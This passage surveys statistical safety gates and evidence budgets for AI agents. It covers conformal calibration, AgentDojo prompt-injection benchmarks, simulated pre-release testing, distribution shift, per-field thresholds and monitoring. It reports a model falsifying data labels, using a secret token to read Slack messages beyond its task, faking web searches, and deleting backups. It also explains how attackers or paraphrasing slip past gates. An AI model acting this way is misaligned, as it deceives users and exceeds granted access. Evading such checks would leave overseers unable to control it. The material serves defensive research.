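Replay is accurate only if the gate doesn't affect the agent's behavior before stopping it. If the gate also gives warnings, the engineer has to record new episodes with the warnings in place, as with ProbGuard. The guarantee ends when the gate hands over to a person, so it doesn't cover the person's later mistakes.

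G-CARB is a version of CARB that selects which earlier records the scorer receives, though the ledger still covers every executed action. It links an earlier record to a later action if they share an identifier, if the action lists the record as an input, or if the action repeats text from it. For the email, G-CARB would keep the certificate and the note and leave out unrelated work. The score is a sum of fixed weights, and the gate doesn't need to call a language model. The largest weight, 0.52, applies when a chain of links connects private data to an outgoing action.

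### Episode harm on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks for a user while some of the tool results they read contain an attacker's instructions. Yu and colleagues used 984 recorded episodes for each of two older models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They averaged the results over 200 random splits of the episodes into equal calibration and test sets.

The table compares a gate calibrated on the harmful-step rate with one calibrated on the ledger. The table's ledger gate received a random selection of earlier records, and G-CARB's results were very similar.

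| Model and budget | Episodes with harm, no gate | Step-rate gate: harmful-step rate | Step-rate gate: episodes with harm | Ledger gate: episodes with harm | Ledger gate: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

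The step-rate gate always met its own budget, but in three of the four cases harm was as common as with no gate. The ledger gate kept average episode harm within the budget. This result matches the proposition, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibrating on episodes, because the step-rate gate used only information about the current action.

The ledger gate stopped far more episodes than it needed to. With a 5% budget, it stopped 51.5% of Qwen2.5's episodes, though only 13.3% would have done harm. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% with one. At the same budget, the gate stopped 99.2% of Qwen3's episodes. Calibrating on the right unit doesn't make a gate better at separating harmful episodes from harmless ones.

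Selecting related records didn't help with this either. In three of the four cases, the agents completed 3 to 10 percentage points more tasks with G-CARB than with a gate that used the full history, but selecting records at random brought a similar gain. This may be because the scorer's weights raise the score for any private record or injected instruction, even one unrelated to the proposed action. Dropping records at random therefore also reduces needless stops.

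The selection did matter in artificial episodes that Yu and colleagues built to test it. In one set, 80 episodes leaked data and 240 similar ones were harmless. Every gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, the gate with the full history stopped a third, and the gate with random records stopped two-thirds.

However, G-CARB missed every leak once the researchers had removed both the identifiers and the matching text. An agent could break the text match by paraphrasing a private record, and the ledger could miss the same leak because it checks for exact markers in private data. The measured harm would then be too low, and the conformal guarantee would apply only to the harm that the ledger recorded.

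### How many clean runs a small budget needs

The conformal rule adds one harmful case to those on record, so no threshold can meet a budget below $1/(n+1)$, even if all $n$ recorded episodes are harmless. With 492 calibration episodes, the smallest possible budget is about 0.2%. The engineer can still meet a smaller budget by stopping every action, but that requires no calibration.

A direct test has a similar limit. If the true risk of harm per run is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all free of harm is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p=3/n$. So if no run causes harm, $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions this *rule of three* as a common tool in medicine.

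| Risk budget per episode | Fewest episodes for the conformal rule | Clean runs for a 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | about 3 million |

The conformal rule needs fewer cases because its limit holds only on average over calibration sets, while the direct test gives 95% confidence about one agent. In the direct test, one failure raises the number of runs required for a 0.01% limit from 30,000 to about 47,000.

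Estimating a risk takes many more runs than showing that it is below a limit. *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a method for finding rare failures, calculates that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

A small sample may contain no failures even when there is a risk of them, which makes the risk easy to miss. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools were supposed to fail at random at set rates. At the three lowest rates, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, none of the 90 groups of up to 50 trials contained a failure. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the effect of failures at those rates, though a curve of the results would have suggested that the effect vanished.

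The runs also have to cover varied tasks. An engineer who runs 300 tasks 100 times each without harm has 30,000 clean runs, but they are mostly evidence about those 300 tasks. If one task in 200 always leads to harm, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 is such a task.

A result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card shows how narrowly such evidence can apply. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). In another 20,000 runs, the prompt also explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, that supports an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate of falsification, but only for the prompt with the explanation.

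If a harm requires several steps to succeed, engineers can test each step separately and so need fewer runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers place the agent just before each milestone ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as one. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that bound for only ten attempts. An agent that saves notes between sessions may be closer to the second case.

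This result assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the episode. The test doesn't check this assumption, and it may not hold. For example, an agent that has already found a powerful access token may pass later milestones much more easily than one that starts from the prepared state.

### Simulating a release on past tasks

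Developers can get many varied cases from records of how people used earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one way to do this. The researchers cut off a past conversation after a user message and have a new model write the next turn. Grader models then check the result for known kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates of misbehavior with those from the simulation.

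They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall, but the simulation did better on most behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

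Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and servers, and developers can't safely let an untested model act on live ones. OpenAI gives another language model access to the original record and a copy of the code, and has it produce the tool results. It used this method on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

A monitor rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. This definition is close to that of a harmful side effect. OpenAI reports 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

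From 34 flags, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 0.04% to 0.09%. This range is precise enough to test a budget of 0.1%, at least for the behavior that the monitor detects on tasks like these. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions in a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit for the rate of level 4 flags is about one in 18,000.

These rates call for caution, partly because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could come from missed cases. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. However, Astra was flagged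 more often for searching for credentials, which is how the PocketOS incident began.

Each simulated case is one turn, which may include many tool calls, but some tasks take several turns. If a task takes ten turns with a 0.063% risk in each, its total risk can be as high as 0.63%. The method replaces only the last turn, so harm that builds up over several simulated turns wouldn't appear at all.

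### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which nothing has gone wrong. For each query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the bad output. They calculate it from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many answers to the same query.

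Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method converts it to a score, $\psi_n=-\ln(-\ln p_n)$, because statistical theory suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose an engineer estimates the chance of a wrong deletion for each of 1,000 different requests to the storage agent. One request in 100 has a chance above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a chance above 0.1%. A line through those two points predicts that one request in 10,000 has a chance above 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has a chance above 2.1%. A few unusual requests may therefore be dangerous even though the agent has never deleted the wrong folder.

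Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries meant to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also tested whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but only in multiple-choice questions.

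A tenfold error is acceptable for deciding where to look for problems but too large for checking a budget. If the forecast is 0.01%, the true figure could easily be 0.1%. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

Another approach makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights so that it produces a chosen bad output more often. They then weight each sampled output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain destructive command, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

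They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, comparing its results with reference probabilities they had estimated separately. In the tests that were easiest to check, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the method estimates the risk for only one fixed prompt at a time. It would help the storage agent's engineer measure how often random variation leads to a bad deletion in a known situation, but not how often such situations occur.

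### Evidence for a very small budget

To support a budget of 0.1% per episode, an engineer could run the current version of the agent on about 3,000 varied tasks drawn from its real work and check each run for harm without relying on the agent's own account. If no run does harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the check catches only half of the harmful episodes, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a limit of 0.2%, twice the budget.

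Testing a budget of one in a million directly would take three million clean runs, and a new model could replace the agent before the tests were finished. Other industries don't rely on such tests alone. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space habitats, notes that aviation guidance aims to limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers check designs against this target by combining calculated probabilities with other kinds of assurance, rather than by flying a billion hours.

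An agent's developer could similarly combine evidence about separate safeguards. Suppose 3,000 clean runs show that the agent wrongly deletes a database in at most 0.1% of episodes, and 3,000 successful restorations show that the backup fails at most 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one in a million on both failures happening together, based on 6,000 tests.

The multiplication is valid only if the second figure is the chance that the backup fails *after the agent has made this mistake*. At PocketOS, the volume the agent deleted also held the backups, so tests that restored a database after an ordinary disk failure would not have measured the actual risk. The engineer would need to test restoration after deletions made with the agent's credentials, and confirm that those credentials can't delete or change the backup.

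## When conditions change or someone attacks

Clean runs and calibrated thresholds are evidence about past cases. Researchers disagree about how useful that evidence is once an agent gets new tools, serves new users or faces an attacker. Some want to restore the risk guarantee with wider margins, reweighting or frequent recalibration. Others doubt that a probability estimated from past cases means much against an attacker, and prefer rules that hold no matter what the agent reads.

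Suppose an engineer calibrates the storage agent's gate on last year's folders with a budget of 1%. The guarantee can then fail in four ways:

- The assumed distribution is wrong. The engineer treats the time between two uses of a folder as normally distributed, but auditors open some folders only once a year.
- The mix of tasks changes. The agent used to clean up test output, and now it also cleans up the finance department's server.
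- The average hides a bad subgroup. If legal folders are 5% of the total and account for every loss, a 1% overall rate means that one legal deletion in five goes wrong.
- An attacker chooses the cases, by planting files that lead the agent to a harmful deletion and that the gate scores as harmless.

### A margin for an unknown distribution

The usual remedy for a doubtful distribution is to plan for many distributions at once. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on robot motion planning, describes *distributionally robust optimization* as planning against the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones, called an *ambiguity set*. If $\mathcal{P}$ is that set and $\Delta$ the risk budget, the chance constraint becomes

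$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ P[\text{violation}]\le\Delta .$$

A common choice is the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, a set that *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints* (2020) uses for robots. For a single quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses Cantelli's inequality to derive a margin of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\Delta)/\Delta}$ above the mean.

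Suppose the storage agent deletes a folder only after nobody has used it for a set number of days. For folders that people still need, the gaps between uses average 60 days, with a standard deviation of 30.

| Permitted chance that a gap exceeds the waiting time | Waiting time if gaps are Gaussian | Waiting time for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 109 days (1.64 standard deviations above the mean) | 191 days (4.36) |
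| 0.5% | 137 days (2.58) | 483 days (14.1) |

If the engineer waits 137 days and the gaps aren't Gaussian, the true chance of a longer gap can be as high as 13% instead of 0.5%. Waiting 483 days keeps that chance at or below 0.5% for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation, but the disk may be full long before then. The difference between the two waiting times grows quickly as the risk budget shrinks, because very long gaps are extremely unlikely under a Gaussian distribution but can be more likely under others with the same mean and standard deviation.

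The mean and standard deviation are estimates. In *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026) add a term to the margin to allow for errors in both. This term grows with the size of the possible error. For systems with linear dynamics, they compute the margin in advance, so it doesn't complicate planning while the system runs.

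More data can't shrink a margin that covers every distribution with a known mean and covariance. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an ambiguity set built around recorded runs. The set contains all distributions within a given radius of the records, measured by *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If no recorded gap is longer than 200 days, any probability of a gap over 300 days must have moved at least 100 days. With a radius of half a day, that probability is at most 0.5/100, or 0.5%. The radius can shrink as records accumulate.

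A guarantee requires a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence. Gracia and colleagues compute such a radius, but they write that earlier sampling-based planners of this kind seem to use it as a tuning parameter. Their method also needs independent recorded runs of the same system, so a set learned from last year's folders might not contain next year's distribution.

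### Planning with an inaccurate model

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, July 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a distribution for the errors. The method starts with an approximate model of a robot and a collection of planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, it finds plans that work in the model, runs them on the real system, and records the largest gap between the predicted and actual paths. For a 10% limit on failures, it chooses a distance that roughly 90% of these gaps don't exceed. It then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that distance, so any ordinary planner can use the approximate model as if it were exact.

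The simulated tests used a car that was 5% to 20% slower than its model and a small aircraft whose model was a neural network. The method was calibrated on 100 problems and tested on another 100. For the aircraft, the share of returned plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% with a target of 30% to 100% with a target of 90%. Plans made without the extra margin succeeded about 55% of the time. However, the planner found plans for fewer problems as the target rose.

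Natraj and colleagues emphasize that their guarantee is an average over planning problems and doesn't apply to each one. If one problem in 20 has an icy floor, the robot can fail on every icy floor and still meet a 10% limit. The limit is also a share of all problems, including those where the planner finds no plan. If it finds plans for only half the problems, the proof allows up to 20% of those plans to fail, although nothing like that happened in the tests.

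### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose that at the gate's current threshold, the agent loses a needed file in 0.2% of cases with test output and 8% of cases with finance folders. If finance folders make up a tenth of cases, the overall risk is 0.98%, just within the budget. If they make up half, the risk rises to 4.1%, even though the agent judges both kinds of folder as well as before. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, which *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes the same.

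The standard correction reweights the past cases, as *Conformal Policy Control* does when the agent's own policy changes. Here the weight of case $x_i$ is its probability under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one:

$$w_i=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)},\qquad \hat R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,L_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Each finance folder in the old records then counts as 5 cases and each folder of test output as 0.56. The weighted risk at the current threshold is 4.1%, so the engineer knows to lower the threshold. Engineers can in principle compute the weights exactly when only the policy changes, but they have to estimate them when the tasks change. An engineer who expects finance folders to make up 20% of the new mix would calculate a risk of 1.8%, less than half the true figure.

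*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that errors in the weights add to the error in the estimated risk. Large weights also require more data, because a few rare cases then dominate the average. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but generally biases it.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much certification depends on knowing the weights. A system had to answer at least a stated share of the new questions while keeping errors among its answers within a limit. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified both conditions in 583 with the exact weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. It never certified a system that broke either condition. The paper also proves that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, no fixed amount of data is enough for every case. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia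 articles to questions about news, the method certified nothing.

By contrast, Bai and Jin found that their method kept risk within its limit using estimated weights in three simulated shifts of varying complexity. The two results are compatible because Bai and Jin's method doesn't have to guarantee a minimum number of answers. A gate can make up for uncertain weights by stopping more often, unless it must also allow a minimum amount of work.

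Estimated weights can also fail without warning. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) reweighted the calibration data of four classifiers that detect harmful text. For three of them, the program that estimated the weights separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old case the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing each input to 32 numbers first recovered much of the lost accuracy on one type of shift.

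Even perfect weights can't help if the outcomes change while the inputs stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that every weight is then 1. For example, if the payroll program starts to read a folder it never used before, the directory listing may look the same, but deleting the folder is now harmful.

An engineer can instead leave the weights as they are and keep adjusting the threshold as outcomes come in, as Lekeufack and colleagues did for the robot among pedestrians. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) combined this adjustment with weights that favor past prompts similar to the current one. They proved that the adjustment keeps the long-run rate of violations near the target whatever the weights are. In tests on streams of questions and text completions, the weights brought no consistent benefit over simpler adaptive methods.

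But the average failure rate can take many actions to get close to the target. If $\gamma$ is the size of each adjustment, $\alpha$ the target and $T$ the number of actions, the average is within $(\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target. With a 1% target and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound after 1,000 actions is ten percentage points, so as many as 11% of them could have gone wrong.

### Controlling the error rate at every moment

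Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, want a guarantee that holds at every moment, not only in the long run. In their main example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers a medical assistant releases to fail an automatic check. The hospital keeps training the model on its own cases, so old and new answers aren't exchangeable. A cluster of early failures would already break the contract.

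Their method, from May 2026, tests 15 candidate thresholds at the same time. Each threshold has a running score $E$ that starts at 1 and changes whenever an answer would have passed that threshold:

$$E\leftarrow\begin{cases}E\,(1+\lambda\alpha)&\text{if the answer is correct,}\\ E\,\bigl(1-\lambda(1-\alpha)\bigr)&\text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

$E$ is like the money of a gambler who bets that the threshold is safe. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier results. If the true error rate at that threshold is at or above $\alpha$, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the probability that $E$ *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. A high $E$ is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, however often it is checked. The gate uses the highest threshold whose $E$ has passed the required level, and releases nothing until one has.

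The tests used small models specialized for medicine, mathematics, law and finance. The table shows some of the medical results and one from mathematics.

| Test | Errors without a gate | Budget | Answers released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 23.9% | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 26.0% | 20% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
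| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |

The error rate among released answers never went over the budget in 480 test streams. In five further tests, including one on competition mathematics and two on medical questions, the model trained on its own verified answers between rounds. The method again stayed within its budgets, which ranged from 15% to 40%, and released at least half of the answers.

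Khosravi and Huo also put the questions in adversarial orders. The method had no violations in 160 streams, but it released no answers in nine of the 16 settings. Withholding answers is a reasonable response to a hostile stream, but it contradicts the abstract, which describes the method as releasing answers in every setting.

The assumptions are harder to meet for an agent that deletes files. A reliable checker has to judge every output, including those the gate blocks. For the storage agent, the checker would have to determine right away whether anyone will ever need a folder. The model and its scores may change only between rounds, and a higher threshold must mean a higher error rate. A threshold that was safe must also stay safe, or the engineer has to restart the test at intervals and certify the thresholds again.

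The guarantee also includes an allowance above the budget that shrinks as more outputs are released. In the tests it was 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, which is tolerable with a 20% budget but not with a 1% budget. Small budgets also slow certification. With a 1% budget, 15 thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, the published betting rule needs about 63,000 correct outputs in a row to certify a threshold from scratch. Using the largest bet the method permits would reduce this to about 1,300, but a single mistake would then halve the score.

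### What a gate cannot learn from blocked actions

Other methods also need to check blocked outputs if conditions can change in any way. Kotte proves that under such changes, no gate can guarantee a limit on errors and still release anything if it learns only from the outputs it releases. Suppose the storage agent moves to a new server where every folder is in use. The gate can detect this only by letting a deletion through, and by then it has exceeded the limit. If someone checks the blocked outputs too, the gate can learn that the new server is dangerous before it allows any deletion.

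Kotte calibrated language models on one dataset and tested them on another, for example from names in news articles to names in social media posts. With a 10% error limit, a fixed threshold led to too many errors in 14 of 16 transfers. A threshold that adapted to released outputs did too, at every adjustment speed tested. A monitor that received the outcome of every output, released or not, stayed within the limit in all 16.

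The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%. By the lower bound on stopped actions in Kotte's paper, even a perfect gate would have to withhold 33% to 82% of the outputs, and no reweighting or recalibration could avoid this. Adaptation did help with gradual change. When the data came from successive parts of the same collection, it reduced the share of settings with violations from 60% to 4%.

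An engineer could get full feedback for the storage agent by running blocked deletions in an isolated copy of the server and watching which programs fail. This would show that a nightly payroll program needs a deleted folder, but not that an auditor will need it next spring.

### Failures that an average hides

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, from July 2026, Rahman and colleagues look for hidden subgroups inside a single tool call. An outgoing email has a recipient, a subject and a body. Text from a web page may properly influence the body, but it shouldn't choose the recipient. Rahman and colleagues assign each field a *role*, such as content, credential or target, where a target determines where the action goes. If fields with role $r$ make up a share $p_r$ of all fields, and the overall rate of corrupted fields that get through is at most $\alpha$, then the rate $V(r)$ for that role can be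 as high as

$$V(r)\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

Targets made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so a 1% overall limit allows about 8% of them to be corrupted. In one benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall budget had an overall rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every target field an attacker had changed. A gate that limits only the average rate can protect a rare role only by multiplying the whole budget by $p_r$, the role's share of fields, which also blocks much more harmless work.

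To solve this, they give each role its own threshold and budget, using the ordinary conformal rule. The table shows averages over six language models in replays of recorded attacks.

| Gate | Attacks that corrupted a high-risk field | Tasks completed if the gate rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores a trusted value | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
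| One conformal threshold for all roles | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate thresholds stopped the remaining attacks but interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields. The fixed thresholds, modeled on an existing defense called PACT, were almost as safe and let the agents complete considerably more tasks. But they have no tunable budget and no guarantee, and they held up less well under new conditions.

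Rahman and colleagues tested this by keeping the thresholds unchanged while switching to new models and attacks. Separate conformal thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all eight conditions, while a single conformal threshold did so 57.5% of the time. They also calibrated on three sets of tools and tested on a new fourth set. Separate thresholds met the budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, while a single threshold met it in 12. So a limit set on past cases can still hold for new tools, at least when the fields play similar roles. Rahman and colleagues describe these results as empirical, since the proof no longer applies. Most of the robustness seems to come from separating the roles, because fixed thresholds for each role did just as well in the first test.

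Separating the roles also leaves less data for each one. Each split had at most 22 credential fields for calibration, far too few for a 1% budget, so the gate had to group credentials with other high-risk fields. The guarantee then covers the group as a whole, and the same problem returns on a smaller scale. If credentials make up 5% of the group, a 1% limit allows up to 20% of them to be corrupted.

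*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Someone therefore has to choose which groups of cases get their own guarantees. The engineer can set a separate limit for legal folders, but a problem that affects only folders from a company acquired in 2019 will stay hidden unless someone thinks to check those folders separately.

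### When an attacker chooses the cases

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as a file or web page, contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. A gate calibrated on many such attacks may still have no guarantee against the next one, because the conformal proof assumes that the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for a case that ranks as harmless.

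Suppose a gate misses 1% of harmful actions in typical cases. An attacker who can try 200 independent variations has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The 1% error rate is still correct for typical cases, but it doesn't measure the chance that repeated attempts succeed. An attacker who knows how the scores work may need far fewer attempts.

The share of fields under attack matters too. If 1% of the recorded fields were under attack and the gate let half of those attacks through, attacks got through on 0.5% of all fields, within a 1% budget. If someone then attacks every field, that share rises to 50%. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. That limit still depends on future attacks resembling the recorded ones.

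The study tested a threshold frozen on the old attacks against new ones in which the planted values no longer appeared word for word in the text. The threshold let corrupted values through in 4.8% of all target fields on average and up to 60% in the worst case, against a budget of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate down to 0.04%. In another test, the attacker picked the least detectable of several successful attempts, and separate thresholds for each role still let no corrupted values through. That is encouraging, but the study excluded attackers who optimize their text directly against a model, so it doesn't show what a more determined attacker could do.

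Rules that restrict the agent's tools don't require estimating probabilities for an adversary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent and counts it as secure if injected text can't make it leak anything that the reference couldn't. It proves that, for a defined class of injections, an agent is secure in this sense if the tools open to injection are revoked when it first reads untrusted text and never granted back. The theorem, which was checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, holds under the stated conditions however the model responds.

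Because of those conditions, the theorem doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret, tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, or an untrusted planner. Such a rule can also block a lot of useful work. If the storage agent lost its delete command as soon as it opened an unfamiliar file, it could hardly inspect folders before deleting them. A practical system might use such rules for its most dangerous tools and a calibrated gate for the rest.

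### What monitoring could catch in time

A monitor can look for changed conditions without data on whether any action did harm. Leong's monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores of a safety classifier with scores from its original conditions, and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. It detected 86.8% of the changes without first raising a false alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs.

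These changes were easy to notice because most of the new inputs were harmful and the original ones were not. On the mixed traffic that a real service receives, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. A monitor of this kind can't detect a change that leaves the scores the same, such as the payroll program's new use of an old folder. It would also miss a single planted file among thousands of ordinary ones.

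Outcomes that arrive soon enough can reveal such changes. Khosravi and Huo recommend watching the average squared error of the model's confidence scores and considering an early restart when it stays more than 20% above its starting level. When Rahman and colleagues made their detector gradually noisier, the violation rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7% with a frozen threshold but stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% with repeated recalibration, which needs newly labeled cases each time.

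The storage agent's labels could arrive late. If a program reads a folder once a quarter, nobody may notice the loss for three months. At 30 deletions a day, the agent would have made about 2,700 more by then, all under a threshold that no longer met its budget. Recalibrating at that point would protect only the folders that remain.

The engineer can gain time by keeping deleted folders recoverable for longer than it takes to discover a mistake. A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would have been enough at PocketOS, where customers exposed the loss the next morning. The storage agent would need to keep deleted quarterly payroll files for at least three months, and deleted files for an annual audit for more than a year.
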